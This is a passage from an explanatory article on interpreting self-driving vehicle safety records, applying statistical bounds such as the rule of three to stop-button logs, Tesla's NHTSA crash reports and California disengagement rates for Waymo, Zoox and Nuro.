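If a log automatically records every press on every trip, a total of zero is evidence that nobody pressed the button. California's monthly reports are similar, because a company with no system failures has to say so. A report that doesn't mention a press is much weaker evidence, because its author may have had no reason to mention one. Some reports also exclude most presses under their rules, so they would look the same however often operators pressed the button.

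In a spreadsheet, all of these can appear as the same empty column. Tesla's crash reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, contain an example. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) reports that Tesla first entered a remote operator in the form's operator-type field for a crash in Houston in May 2026. An earlier search of that field would have found no crashes under remote control, but Tesla's written descriptions, which it withheld until May 2026, include two earlier crashes in which a remote operator was driving.

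A programme can make a record with no stop-button presses easier to trust by having the crew press the button during the check before each drive. The log should then contain one test press per trip. If the test presses are missing, the log was not working and cannot show whether anyone pressed the button during the drive.

### What can explain a true zero

When a working log shows no button press during a drive, at least seven explanations are possible, and more than one may apply.

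| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| No hazard arose | Video and sensor data show an easy route with nothing in the car's way |
| The system coped | Replays show hazards, and the car slowed or steered in good time |
| The operator used the brake or wheel | Pedal and steering data show takeovers at those moments |
| The operator missed the hazard | Road video shows a near miss while cabin video shows the operator looking elsewhere |
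| There was no time | The hazard became visible later than the operator could have responded |
| The button failed | Cabin video shows a press that has no matching log entry, or a test press fails |
| Something discouraged the operator from pressing | Interviews, written policy, or fewer presses when a manager or guest is on board |

An uneventful route gives the developer no information about how the system handles hazards. A difficult route on which the car handled every hazard is much better evidence, but the button log is empty in both cases. In the fatal Tempe crash, the safety driver steered at the last instant, so a log that counted only stop-button presses would also have been empty.

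The hardest explanation to check is that safety drivers were discouraged from pressing the button, because discouragement leaves no trace in the vehicle's data. Hard stops can hurt people, and each press may lead to paperwork or an awkward conversation with an engineer who thinks it was unnecessary. Crews will also probably press the button less often if the programme praises them for low press counts.

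Bloomfield and colleagues recommend testing a safety argument by listing its "defeaters", or reasons a claim might not hold. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the claim. For example, a programme might claim that nobody pressed the button because nothing went wrong. A video of the car running a stop sign while the monitor reads a message would rebut that claim. The fact that nobody has tested the button since spring would undercut it, even if every drive went well. The programme has to withdraw the claim in the first case, but in the second it may be able to keep it by testing the button and its log.

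### The rule of three

Even a true zero doesn't rule out hazards, because a short record can be clean by luck. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three to estimate how frequent an event could be if it has not yet happened.

Here, a hazard means a situation in which the operator ought to press the stop button. Assume for now that the operator always does so and that the log records every press. If hazards arise independently at a constant average rate of h per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is:

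chance of no hazards = e^(−h × n)

The 95% upper bound on h is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−h × n) = 0.05

h × n = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3

h ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 10,000 miles without a press, the 95% upper bound is 3 hazards per 10,000 miles, or one per 3,333 miles. The true rate may be far lower. If it were above the bound, fewer than 1 in 20 programmes of this length would finish without a press. The probability that the true rate is below the bound also depends on what was known about the vehicle beforehand, so it may not be 95%.

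In practice, operators miss hazards and logs miss presses. Let p be the chance that the operator presses when needed, and r the chance that the record includes the press. Recorded presses then occur at a rate of h × p × r per mile, and the same steps give:

h ≈ 3 ÷ (n × p × r)

| Chance of pressing (p) | Chance of recording (r) | Upper bound after 10,000 miles with no recorded press |
|---|---|---|
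| 1 | 1 | One hazard per 3,333 miles |
| 0.7 | 1 | One per 2,333 miles |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | One per 1,167 miles |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | One per 333 miles |

If either p or r is zero, clean miles give no bound, however many there are. In a car with pedals, p can easily be zero, because a safety driver who sees a hazard will brake instead of pressing the stop button. In that case, the programme should count every takeover as well as every press, and let p be the chance of either.

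The formula assumes a constant hazard rate, but software and routes change. If 9,000 of the 10,000 miles came from an older software version, the current version has only 1,000 miles without a button press, and its bound is one hazard per 333 miles even if p and r are 1. The same applies if most of the miles were on quiet roads and the claim is about city streets.

The formula also assumes that hazards occur independently of one another. A badly marked construction site can cause five hazards in an afternoon and none after it closes, so miles that happened to miss such sites are weaker evidence than the formula implies. Operators may also be least attentive where hazards are most common, and using an average value of p would then make the bound too optimistic.

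Finally, nobody should choose which car or period to report after seeing the results. If each of 20 cars has a 5% chance of going a year without a press, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. A company that publishes only that car's record has shown very little.

### Estimating the chances of pressing and recording

A programme can't estimate p from a count of zero presses alone, because a good car with an alert monitor and a bad car with an inattentive one can produce the same log, provided the bad car hasn't hit anything. It has to estimate p from situations in which somebody knows that a press was needed.

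The staged drills described earlier provide such situations. Suppose operators respond correctly to 20 out of 20 staged hazards. The chance of that result is p multiplied by itself 20 times, so the 95% lower bound is:

p^20 = 0.05

p = 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.86

With this value of p and a perfect log, 10,000 miles without a press give an upper bound of one hazard per 2,870 miles. But this calculation combines two 95% bounds, either of which could be wrong, so it guarantees only 90% confidence. For 95% overall, each bound needs 97.5% confidence. The 3 in the formula then becomes 3.7, the lower bound on p falls to 0.83, and the upper bound on the hazard rate rises to about one per 2,250 miles.

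Better estimates require many more drills. Operators would have to succeed in 29 out of 29 drills for a lower bound of 0.90, and in 59 out of 59 for 0.95. If they succeed in only 18 out of 20, the lower bound drops to about 0.72. The drills should be spread across the fleet's operators, because 20 successes by the best operator don't show how well the others would do.

These bounds also apply only to hazards like those staged. An operator who stops for a dummy in daylight may not notice a thin chain across a car park entrance, like the one a Tesla robotaxi drove into in September 2025. If the drills took place at the start of a shift and detection later fell by 30%, as in one of the simulator studies described earlier, p would fall from 0.86 to about 0.60 and the bound would loosen to one hazard per 2,000 miles.

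Reviewers can estimate p under ordinary test conditions from video of the road. They watch the footage without knowing what the operator did, mark each moment that called for a press, and then check the log. At an average of 20 mph, 10,000 miles take 500 hours, so most programmes would review a random sample. Suppose reviewers watch 1,000 miles and find four hazards, none of which led to a press. The 95% upper bound on p is then 0.53. The full 10,000 miles probably contain around 40 hazards, so a log with no presses is evidence that the operators fail to press when they should.

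If the reviewers find no hazards in those 1,000 miles, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one hazard per 333 miles without using p. This is looser than a bound from all 10,000 miles, but it doesn't depend on the operator having been awake. Reviewers can miss hazards too, so the programme can check them by mixing in clips from staged drills.

The chance of recording, r, is easier to test. If a crew presses the button 50 times on a closed track and the log shows all 50, the 95% lower bound on r is 0.94. This test covers only the vehicle's own log. For a public record, r also includes the chance that somebody classifies the press as reportable, sends it to the regulator and does not withhold it.

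### Tesla's crash reports from Austin

Tesla's first robotaxis in Austin had safety monitors with a stop control. In *New data reveals how often Tesla's Robotaxis hit trouble*, McDee (2025) described the monitors as having a finger on a kill switch and noted that Tesla had released no data on how often they had to step in. The remaining source is the crash reports, but the reporting rules exclude any press that prevented a crash.

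NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires companies to report certain crashes if the automated driving system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. A crash means a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. If a monitor presses the stop button and the car stops just before hitting a truck, the company has nothing to report. The press could appear in a report only if a crash happened anyway, or if the sudden stop contributed to one, for instance when the car behind ran into another vehicle.

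At least one monitor did press the button, to stop for the reversing UPS truck. The order was already in force, but the crash data don't include that press because there was no crash.

The crash reports support no bound on the rate of hazards, because r is zero for every press that worked. Fortune (2026) estimates that the Austin fleet had driven more than 800,000 miles by mid-January 2026. If there had been no presses in that distance, the rule of three would give a bound of one hazard per 267,000 miles, but the crash reports cannot establish that there were none.

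Even the mileage is doubtful. Fortune reports about 700,000 paid miles by the end of November, while Electrek's *Tesla starts Robotaxi rides without safety monitor in Austin* cites a Tesla disclosure of 250,000 miles through early November. A fleet that usually had fewer than 10 cars running could not have driven another 450,000 miles in a few weeks, so the two figures probably count different things.

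For almost a year, the public could not read what had happened in the crashes. NHTSA lets companies claim confidentiality for three fields: the system version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the narrative (the written description of the crash). Under the order, companies are supposed to bracket only the text that needs protection. Tesla withheld every narrative in full, and was the only company with automated driving systems to do so, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*.

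In April 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026) asked NHTSA to stop companies from redacting entire narratives. Consumer Reports (2026) accepted that some technical specifications deserve protection but also objected to the redaction of potentially critical crash details. In May, Tesla filed new versions of its reports that included all 17 narratives. The narratives cover July 2025 to March 2026, and a safety monitor was in the car each time.

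| What happened | Crashes | What the published accounts mention about the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Another road user hit the Tesla while it was stopped or creeping forward | 7 | One later reported pain and sought medical evaluation |
| The automated driving system hit a stationary object | 5 | Only that a monitor was present |
| A remote operator drove into a fence or barricade | 2 | Both had asked for help |
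| A dog or a reversing car moved into the Tesla's path | 2 | Only that a monitor was present |
| A tyre punctured and the car touched a kerb as it pulled over | 1 | Only that a monitor was present |

None of these accounts mentions a stop-button press, but they are condensed and may have left one out. For example, Electrek's account of the fence crash includes the monitor's request for help, which *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) omits. The full text in NHTSA's files is a better place to check, but if no press appears there, that would show only that Tesla did not mention one.

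In most of the seven crashes in the first row, the car was already stationary, so pressing the button would not have helped. In the five collisions with stationary objects, the system hit a metal chain, a trailer hitch, an electrical pole, a kerb and a parked tow truck at 1 to 18 mph, and a timely stop would have prevented each one. The monitors may not have seen the danger. The car was reversing when it hit the pole and the kerb, and its left mirror, on the far side from a monitor in the passenger seat, hit the tow truck. The monitors may instead have seen the danger too late or pressed the button without effect. The narratives are too short to show which explanation is right.

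It is uncertain where every monitor was sitting. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* places the monitor behind the wheel in both remote-operator crashes, but one of them happened in July 2025, when other accounts had Tesla's monitors in the passenger seat. The operator field doesn't settle the question, because NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), a guide to the data fields used until June 2025, defines an in-vehicle operator only as a non-consumer inside the vehicle. A monitor behind the wheel would probably have used the brake pedal, so the lack of a button press would not be surprising.

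### Why crash reports can't supply the missing chance

The five collisions with stationary objects don't show whether Tesla's monitors pressed the stop button in time often or rarely, because the crash data include their failures but not their successes.

The same problem affects a much larger data set. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) presents NHTSA's analysis of 1,493 crashes reported between July 2021 and June 2025. In 38 of them, a light vehicle with a safety driver ran into something in front of it. The automated driving system was still on at impact in 21 cases, the driver had deliberately switched it off in 10, and it was not engaged in 7.

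NHTSA would have received the same 38 reports however many similar crashes safety drivers had prevented, so the reports don't show that drivers intervene in about a quarter of such emergencies. If drivers had prevented 342 similar crashes, they would have dealt successfully with 90% of 380 emergencies. If they had prevented only 38, their success rate would have been 50%.

Electrek makes a similar mistake when it notes that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, because crash reports would not normally include interventions that ended safely. *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, from UA.News, reports five such crashes among 36 reports by October 2026. Tesla does not disclose how often its remote operators take control, so these five could be a large or tiny share of their interventions.

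A few changes to the form would help. The current data show whether the system was engaged at any point in the last 30 seconds, during which a car at 25 mph covers about 335 metres. IIHS wants companies to report the level of automation immediately before impact, which would show whether a human was driving by then. It also wants the operator field to distinguish remote driving from remote assistance. NHTSA could add a field for the operator's last action and its time, with "none" as an option. Reports would then record when nobody pressed the stop button instead of leaving it unstated, though still only for trips that ended in a crash.

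Some narratives also remain unavailable to the public. The number of Tesla's reports on automated driving had grown to 43 by November 2026. But according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*, Tesla withheld the narratives for four September crashes of Cybercabs with test drivers, which NHTSA lists separately as driver assistance. One of those Cybercabs hit a passenger car at 53 mph on a Philadelphia highway, and without the narrative the public can't tell whether the test driver tried to intervene.

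Late reports are another reason to treat a recent count of zero as provisional. NHTSA (2025) opened an audit of the timing of Tesla's crash reports after some arrived in a single batch. Tesla said a data-collection problem had caused the delay and that it had fixed the problem. NHTSA then asked how Tesla's employees had discovered the incidents listed as coming from an internal data review. If a data fault can delay crash reports, it can also delay or lose records of button presses, which people outside the company are less likely to complain about than crashes.

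### Tesla's zeros without a monitor

Tesla also publishes zero counts for cars with no monitor on board. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) reports that Tesla's head of AI cited more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" in July 2026. Taken at face value, this gives an upper bound of one notable incident per 127,000 miles. But the bound depends on what counts as "notable". A scrape against a tree stump at 2 mph might not qualify, and a reader needs to know who decides and whether they decided before or after seeing the incidents.

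The outcomes in Tesla's October figures are more clearly defined. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* reports 3.1 million driverless miles between 22 January and 18 October 2026, with nobody injured by a robotaxi, no airbag deployments, and no pedestrians or cyclists hit. Tesla also estimated how many such collisions human drivers would have had over the same distance. The last column below uses the formula for the chance of no events.

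| Outcome | Tesla's estimate for human drivers | Chance of zero at the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with an injury | 9.1 | About 0.01% |
| Collision with an airbag deployment | 4.1 | About 2% |
| Collision with a pedestrian or cyclist | 0.52 | About 59% |

An airbag deploys whether or not anybody presses a button, so this count doesn't depend on how likely the operator is to press it. Injuries and airbag deployments are also hard to overlook, so they should usually be recorded. If Tesla's estimates for human drivers are fair, the counts of zero injuries and zero airbag deployments are good evidence that its cars did better than human drivers in the conditions in which they drove.

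The pedestrian and cyclist figure is much weaker evidence, because human drivers would more likely than not also have hit nobody over that distance. Zero collisions rule out the human rate at the 95% level only if human drivers would be expected to have at least 3 over the same distance. At Tesla's estimated human rate, that would take about 18 million miles.

The injury figure also depends on Tesla's rule of counting an injury only if the robotaxi made the first contact. Under this rule, Tesla left out a crash in which another vehicle pushed an SUV into a stationary robotaxi and an occupant of the pushing vehicle went to hospital. The rule is a reasonable way to exclude crashes the robotaxi could not have prevented, but the comparison will favour Tesla unless the estimate for human drivers follows it too.

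### Counting emergency stops on shuttles

Shuttles suit this kind of analysis better than robotaxis because many have no steering wheel or pedals, so the attendant relies on the stop button. Espeland lists 15 shuttle crashes, but crash data can't replace a count of stops because the reporting rules exclude every stop that ended safely.

Anyone who publishes a trial's stop count should also publish the reason for each stop, and separate the attendant's button presses from the shuttle's automatic emergency stops. In the Las Vegas collision, the attendant pressed the button when the shuttle was about to stop anyway, so a count alone would have overstated the button's role. If he had only waved at the truck driver, that day's count would have been zero despite the collision.

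Suppose a campus trial covers 4,000 miles and reports nine presses by attendants. Six came when the shuttle was already braking for an obstacle, and three were accidental, so the record contains no presses prompted by the shuttle's failure to react. For that type of failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one per 1,333 miles if p and r are both 1. Using the earlier lower bounds on p and r, from 20 successful drills and 50 logged test presses, raises the upper bound to about one per 1,080 miles. The overall confidence is then at least 85%, because the result combines three separate bounds.

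The nine presses make this zero more believable than it would be in an empty log, because they show that the button was connected, the log was recording and the attendants were willing to press when in doubt. Training the attendants to avoid the six cautious stops would make the record tidier but remove some of the evidence that it can be trusted.

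## Calculating and comparing disengagement rates

Miles per disengagement is the miles a fleet drives in automated mode divided by the disengagements it reports. News outlets long used California's figures to rank companies, although a company's figure can depend as much on the roads and the reporting policy as on the car.

### The calculation and its uncertainty

Waymo's 2017 figures are a useful historical example. According to Edelstein (2018), in *California Reports Highlight Autonomous Cars’ Shortcomings*, its cars had 63 disengagements over 352,545 miles:

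352,545 ÷ 63 = 5,596 miles per disengagement

A rate of 0.18 disengagements per 1,000 miles equals about 5,600 miles per disengagement. To combine several months, an analyst should divide total miles by total disengagements rather than average the monthly results. If a fleet drives 1,000 miles with one disengagement in May and 1,000 miles with ten in June, the monthly figures are 1,000 and 100 miles per disengagement, which average 550. The correct figure is 2,000 ÷ 11, or about 182.

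If the same cars had driven the same distance again, chance alone would have changed the count. When disengagements happen independently at a constant average rate, the count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. This gives a rough 95% interval:

63 ± 1.96 × √63 = 47 to 79 disengagements

The exact method finds two limits. At the lower limit, a fleet would have 63 or more disengagements only 2.5% of the time. At the upper limit, it would have 63 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The limits are 48.4 and 80.6 expected disengagements:

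352,545 ÷ 80.6 ≈ 4,370 miles

352,545 ÷ 48.4 ≈ 7,280 miles

So the data are consistent with rates from one disengagement per 4,370 miles to one per 7,280. Waymo's 2016 rate, one per 5,128 miles based on the figures given earlier, falls inside that range, so the apparent improvement from 2016 to 2017 could be due to chance.

The true uncertainty is probably larger because disengagements, like the hazards described earlier, can cluster. If every underlying problem produced four disengagements, the 63 events would represent about 16 problems, and the interval would be roughly twice as wide.

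### California's last disengagement figures

Companies drove more than 9 million test miles on California's public roads between December 2024 and November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). That was about twice the previous year's 4,498,066 miles, reported in the DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025).

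The company figures below come from Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* (2026), an advocacy group's summary of California DMV data. The intervals use the exact Poisson method.

| Company and reporting year | Miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox, 2025 | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 | 39,300 to 99,300 |
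| Waymo, 2025 | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 | 16,600 to 22,400 |
| Nuro, 2025 | 157,561 | 244 | 646 | 570 to 735 |
| Nuro, 2024 | 210,544 | 103 | 2,044 | 1,690 to 2,500 |

Zoox has the best rate but also the widest interval relative to that rate, because it had only 20 disengagements. Ten more would have cut its figure to about 40,500 miles per disengagement. The figure was once far lower, at 160 miles in 2017 and 1,627 in 2020, according to The Robot Report, a trade publication.

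The three fleets account for 4.7 million miles in 2025, little more than half of the state's total. Consumer Watchdog does not identify who drove the rest, or say whether the Waymo figure includes tests without a safety driver. Tesla has no rate to compare because it logged no automated test miles in California in 2025, for the sixth year in a row, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk's California Robotaxi Plan Faces Roadblock*.

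### How the safer system can have the worse rate

Several things besides the quality of the system determine how many disengagements a company reports:

reported disengagements = failures × share caught × share reported + precautionary takeovers reported

Even the number of failures depends on where the cars drive. In this invented example, system A fails half as often as system B on either kind of road. For now, the operators catch every failure and the companies report them all.

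| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on quiet roads | One per 10,000 miles | One per 5,000 miles |
| Failures in the city centre | One per 1,000 miles | One per 500 miles |
| Miles driven | 10,000 quiet, 90,000 city | 90,000 quiet, 10,000 city |
| Disengagements | 1 + 90 = 91 | 18 + 20 = 38 |
| Miles per disengagement | 1,099 | 2,632 |

System A is safer, but B appears more than twice as good because it drives mostly on quiet roads. If each had driven 50,000 miles on each kind of road, A would have had one disengagement per 1,818 miles and B one per 909. California's old reports lack the data for this correction because they gave the type of road for each disengagement but not the miles driven on each type.

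Aurora, a developer of self-driving trucks and cars, reported a steady disengagement rate in 2019 while testing on harder roads. *Aurora's 2019 California DMV Disengagement Report* (Urmson, 2020) gives a rate of 10.6 disengagements per 1,000 automated miles, close to the previous year's 11.5. But in a typical mile, the cars met about three times as many vehicles and nearly ten times as many pedestrians as in 2018. Disengagements per pedestrian encountered fell by about 90%. Urmson, who led the company, said the steady rate was "by design". A company whose software had not improved could say the same, so the claim depends on the encounter figures, which came from Aurora itself.

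A fleet's overall disengagement rate can misrepresent its stable software if the fleet also tests an experimental version. Suppose a fleet drives 90,000 miles on stable software that fails once per 10,000 miles, and 10,000 miles on an experimental version that fails once per 200. It will have 9 + 50 = 59 disengagements, or one per 1,695 miles, although the stable version, which it might release, goes almost six times as far between disengagements. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also warns that testing a newly developed component is likely to produce a different rate from testing a finished system.

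Disengagement rates also depend on how cautious the drivers are. Suppose the company behind system A tells its drivers to take over whenever in doubt, and it reports 60 more takeovers as a result. Its total rises from 91 to 151, and its miles per disengagement fall to 662, even though the car has not changed and the test is safer. The reverse can happen if drivers come to trust the car more and intervene less.

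Drivers' judgement greatly affects the totals. Kohanpour, Davoodi and Shaaban (2025), in *Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance*, analysed about 39,000 California disengagements, mostly from 2019 to 2022, and found that test drivers started 77% of them.

**Reporting choices.** The freedom companies had under California's old definition, described earlier, can distort a comparison further. Suppose system B's engineers replay its 38 disengagements, conclude that half were unnecessary, and leave those out of the report. Its reported miles per disengagement double to 5,263. System B now appears eight times as good as A, although it fails twice as often on the same roads.

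The choice of filter also determines which events are left out of the count. In *We should be worried about road testing safety metrics, not disengagements*, Koopman imagines a company that reports a takeover only if a simulation shows that the car would have hit something. The company would not report a takeover if the car would have missed a pedestrian by an inch, though few people would call that safe driving.

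The California figures exclude simulation, private roads, other states and commercial service. A company could do its early testing in Arizona and bring only finished software to California, which would make its California rate look better. A company that moved the routes its cars handle best into commercial service would leave the hardest driving in the test record, so its rate would worsen as the service grew.

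The missing commercial mileage is large. By September 2025, California's driverless taxis were carrying passengers nearly five million miles a month, according to Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California*. That monthly total exceeds the test miles all companies drove in the 2024 reporting year.

The old reports also covered tests without a safety driver, in which nobody is in the driver's seat to make a precautionary takeover. Mixing them with supervised tests can raise the average miles per disengagement even if the software is identical. Driverless tests made up 12% of all test miles in the 2024 reporting year, so they should have their own rate.

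### What could explain Nuro's fall

Miles per disengagement fell from 2,044 to 646 at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology for Uber's planned robotaxis. Both figures are consistent with the published counts. Nuro's disengagements per mile rose 3.2-fold (95% interval 2.5 to 4.0), so chance is unlikely to explain the increase unless the disengagements were heavily clustered.

At its 2024 rate, Nuro would have had about 77 disengagements over the miles it drove in 2025. It reported 244, and mileage alone does not explain the other 167 or so.

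Nuro's disengagement count may have risen because its software got worse. The increase could also have come from a new vehicle, since Nuro was preparing a robotaxi with Uber and the carmaker Lucid for San Francisco. Different sensors and busier streets could raise the count even if the software improved. Nuro might also have hired new drivers, told them to be more cautious, tried more experimental software or reported more of its takeovers. We can't distinguish between these explanations from the totals alone.

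Nuro drove about 53,000 fewer miles in 2025 than in 2024, and it may have dropped its easiest routes. But even if those miles had produced no disengagements in 2024, the remaining 157,561 miles would have had all 103, or one per 1,530 miles. Dropping easy miles therefore can't account for most of the fall in miles per disengagement.

Waymo's record shows that a steep fall in miles per disengagement need not be permanent. In 2020, the company reported 21 disengagements in just under 629,000 miles, or about one per 29,900 miles. In 2021, it reported 292, a rate of 0.126 per 1,000 miles, according to the news site TechYes. This drop to about one per 7,900 miles was steeper than Nuro's. Waymo attributed the increase in disengagements to the introduction of a new vehicle. By 2025, its miles per disengagement had partly recovered to 19,234.

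An analyst investigating Nuro's case should start with the individual entries in the state's files. Many entries from a few cars would suggest a new vehicle or a faulty part. A larger share of disengagements started by drivers would suggest a change in caution or reporting, though drivers also take over more when a car behaves worse. Nuro could make the cause clearer by publishing its miles by software version and road type.

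### What statistical studies of the records found

Researchers have used California's disengagement records to look for trends, patterns in the causes, and ways to predict future disengagements. Most of the results describe systems that companies have since replaced.

Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, studied disengagements at four companies from December 2017 to November 2019. The reports for those years gave the date of each disengagement, whereas earlier reports gave only monthly totals.

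| Company | Vehicles | Miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 2,710,136 | 224 | 12,099 |
| Cruise | 304 | 1,278,661 | 154 | 8,303 |
| Pony AI | 23 | 190,871 | 43 | 4,439 |
| Zoox | 32 | 97,780 | 58 | 1,686 |

An average over two years hides any trend, so Hong and colleagues used a nonhomogeneous Poisson process, a model in which the underlying rate can change over time:

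expected disengagements per day = rate per 1,000 miles on that day × thousands of miles driven that day

The reports gave mileage by month, so the study assumed that each vehicle drove the same distance every day within a month. It then fitted three standard curves from software reliability research and a flexible curve that could follow the data more closely. To estimate the uncertainty, it refitted the flexible curve many times, giving the vehicles new random weights each time.

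Disengagement rates fell for Waymo, Cruise and Pony AI but stayed flat for Zoox, at about 0.6 per 1,000 miles. Waymo and Cruise ended at about 0.05 per 1,000 miles, or one per 20,000 miles. Pony AI's rate appeared to fall a hundredfold, from about 10 to 0.1 per 1,000 miles, but its starting rate is very uncertain because all of its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove very little.

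Hong and colleagues also found little sign that some vehicles in a fleet were more prone to disengagements than others. But the vehicles averaged fewer than two disengagements each, so the analysis could have missed moderate differences.

They interpreted falling rates as improvements in the technology. The model adjusts for the number of miles but not for their difficulty, and the data did not include speed, vehicle model or miles by type of road. Rates would also have fallen if drivers had come to trust the technology more or if the routes had become easier.

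*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) fitted similar models to 51 months of Waymo's data and compared each forecast of disengagements with what happened next. Correcting the models for their past errors improved the forecasts. Yet the study states that the disengagement rate is not an indicator of safety. A company could use such a forecast to plan how many engineers it needs to review events, but a correct forecast of reported disengagements does not show how often the car would have crashed.

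The averages for the whole industry are harder to interpret. The yearly totals in Kohanpour, Davoodi and Shaaban work out as follows.

| Year | Disengagements | Miles | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 18,344 | 2,888,593 | 157 |
| 2020 | 6,934 | 1,986,361 | 286 |
| 2021 | 4,709 | 4,091,517 | 869 |
| 2022 | 8,303 | 5,105,949 | 615 |

Toyota's research institute, Apple and Mercedes-Benz account for 61% of the disengagements in the data set. If one of them tests less or reports fewer precautionary disengagements, the average can improve without any car driving better. The apparent rapid progress and later setback in these numbers may therefore not reflect changes in how well the cars drive. The study also found that 82% of disengagements happened on streets, but without the number of miles driven there, it is unclear whether streets are difficult or companies simply do most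 of their testing on them.

Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, used machine learning to study why cars disengaged. The study's 6,584 disengagement reports from 2023 contained only 312 different descriptions, because companies reused their own templates. Ward used software to identify ten topics in the wording, grouped the descriptions into eight clusters with similar mixtures of topics, and named each cluster by hand.

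One cluster, which Ward called deviations from safe behaviour, contained 3,566 reports, or 54%. In 1,926 of these, the stated cause was an incorrect prediction that led to an unsatisfactory plan for the car's movement. Ward concluded that developers need to study how an error in one component affects others.

That advice is sensible, but the percentages only weakly support it. On average, each description appears in 21 reports, so a company that describes many disengagements in the same words can create a large cluster. The method groups reports with similar wording, so it may separate reports of the same fault if two companies describe it differently. Ward also cites researchers who tried to turn the reports up to 2022 into virtual test scenarios and found that many lacked the detail needed to reconstruct what had happened.

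*Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) provides a cleaned version of the 2017–2019 records in a public repository, so researchers can more easily check the earlier results or try other models.

### The dispute over publishing rates

Consumer Watchdog treats the reports as a public check on what companies say. It used them to argue that Nuro had tested too little, and with results too poor, to supply Uber's robotaxis. The group was also campaigning against an Uber ballot measure that it said would limit the company's liability, so it had a reason to present the figures unfavourably.

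Its headline claim is that Nuro "could not go 700 miles without human intervention". That misreads an average. If disengagements occur at random once per 646 miles, a car has a 34% chance of completing any given 700 miles without one:

e^(−700 ÷ 646) ≈ 0.34

The group also says that Waymo's cars could go nearly 20,000 miles "before the computer disengaged". But Waymo's and Nuro's counts both include disengagements initiated by the driver as well as by the system. The rise in Nuro's disengagements was real and deserved an explanation, but the figures do not show that its technology was unsafe to deploy.

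The broader case for public reports is stronger. Claims Journal (2020) called the figures selective but noted that they were the only standardised measure of the technology available to the American public. The reports have also revealed specific problems. After the 2017 reports, the department asked eight companies for more detail, and Waymo admitted that one of its cars had failed to detect a sign forbidding right turns on red.

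The reported mileage is useful even without the disengagement counts. State records showed that Tesla had not logged the test miles for a driverless service in California, which its chief executive had repeatedly described as months away. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) used 23.4 million miles reported from December 2020 to November 2024 to adjust a growing number of incidents for distance driven. It calculated an average of 1.67 incidents per million miles and found no statistically significant trend in the rate, which suggests that growth in driving explains much of the increase in incidents. However, the mileage covers only testing, so the true rate was lower if the incidents include cars in commercial service.

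Koopman argues that publishing disengagement rates does harm because, once the press and investors treat them as a race, companies have a reason to choose easy miles and let their cars continue in borderline situations. In Koopman's hypothetical example, a test car runs a red light late at night, and the driver, seeing no cross traffic, lets it continue to keep the rate low. The company then reports a lower rate than it would have if the driver had corrected this dangerous error.

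The driver in this example has an incentive to do the job worse, because doing so improves the disengagement rate. How often this incentive changes drivers' behaviour is unknown, and disengagement reports can't show it. A company could check by using the video reviews described earlier to compare the weeks before and after a deadline or funding round.

Koopman recommended that California stop requiring disengagement reports and collect measures of how safely companies conduct their tests. California has now dropped the disengagement reports, but its new system failure reports still depend on drivers taking over, so a driver who lets the car run a red light would still keep the company's count down. The change may make public rankings less common, but it doesn't remove the incentive to avoid takeovers.

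Urmson objects that miles on an empty highway are not comparable to miles in a dense city, and the example of systems A and B supports this. Aurora had an interest in making the objection, because its rate of 10.6 disengagements per 1,000 miles is one per 94 miles, while the best rate any manufacturer reported in California for 2019 was about one per 13,000 miles. The objection could still be valid, and Aurora's figures on traffic and pedestrians supported it better than complaining about rankings alone would have.

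In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) take a position between the two sides. They accept that the reports are valuable for monitoring but argue that evaluators must show a comparison is fair before using the reports to rank systems. They want evaluators to state what ability they are measuring, which events count, how much opportunity there was for those events, where the vehicles drove, how the data were collected and what the comparison is. Companies have the best data on most of these points but benefit from a good result, so Lin and colleagues call for transparent methods and, where possible, independent replication.

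The most convincing position is to publish the records without ranking companies by them, because the flaws in a ranking don't justify hiding the records. A regulator could publish every event alongside the company's reporting policy and its miles, broken down by road type, software version and whether a safety driver was present. Readers could then correct for some of these differences themselves. There would still be an incentive to avoid disengagements, so the regulator would also need to check that drivers intervene when they should.

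### When a rate is useful

A disengagement rate is most useful when a company compares its own software versions on the same routes, at similar times of day, with the same instructions to drivers and the same counting rule. Differences in roads and reporting then largely cancel out. For this comparison, the company should count every unprompted takeover, even those that no regulator requires it to report, so that engineers' later judgements do not affect the total.

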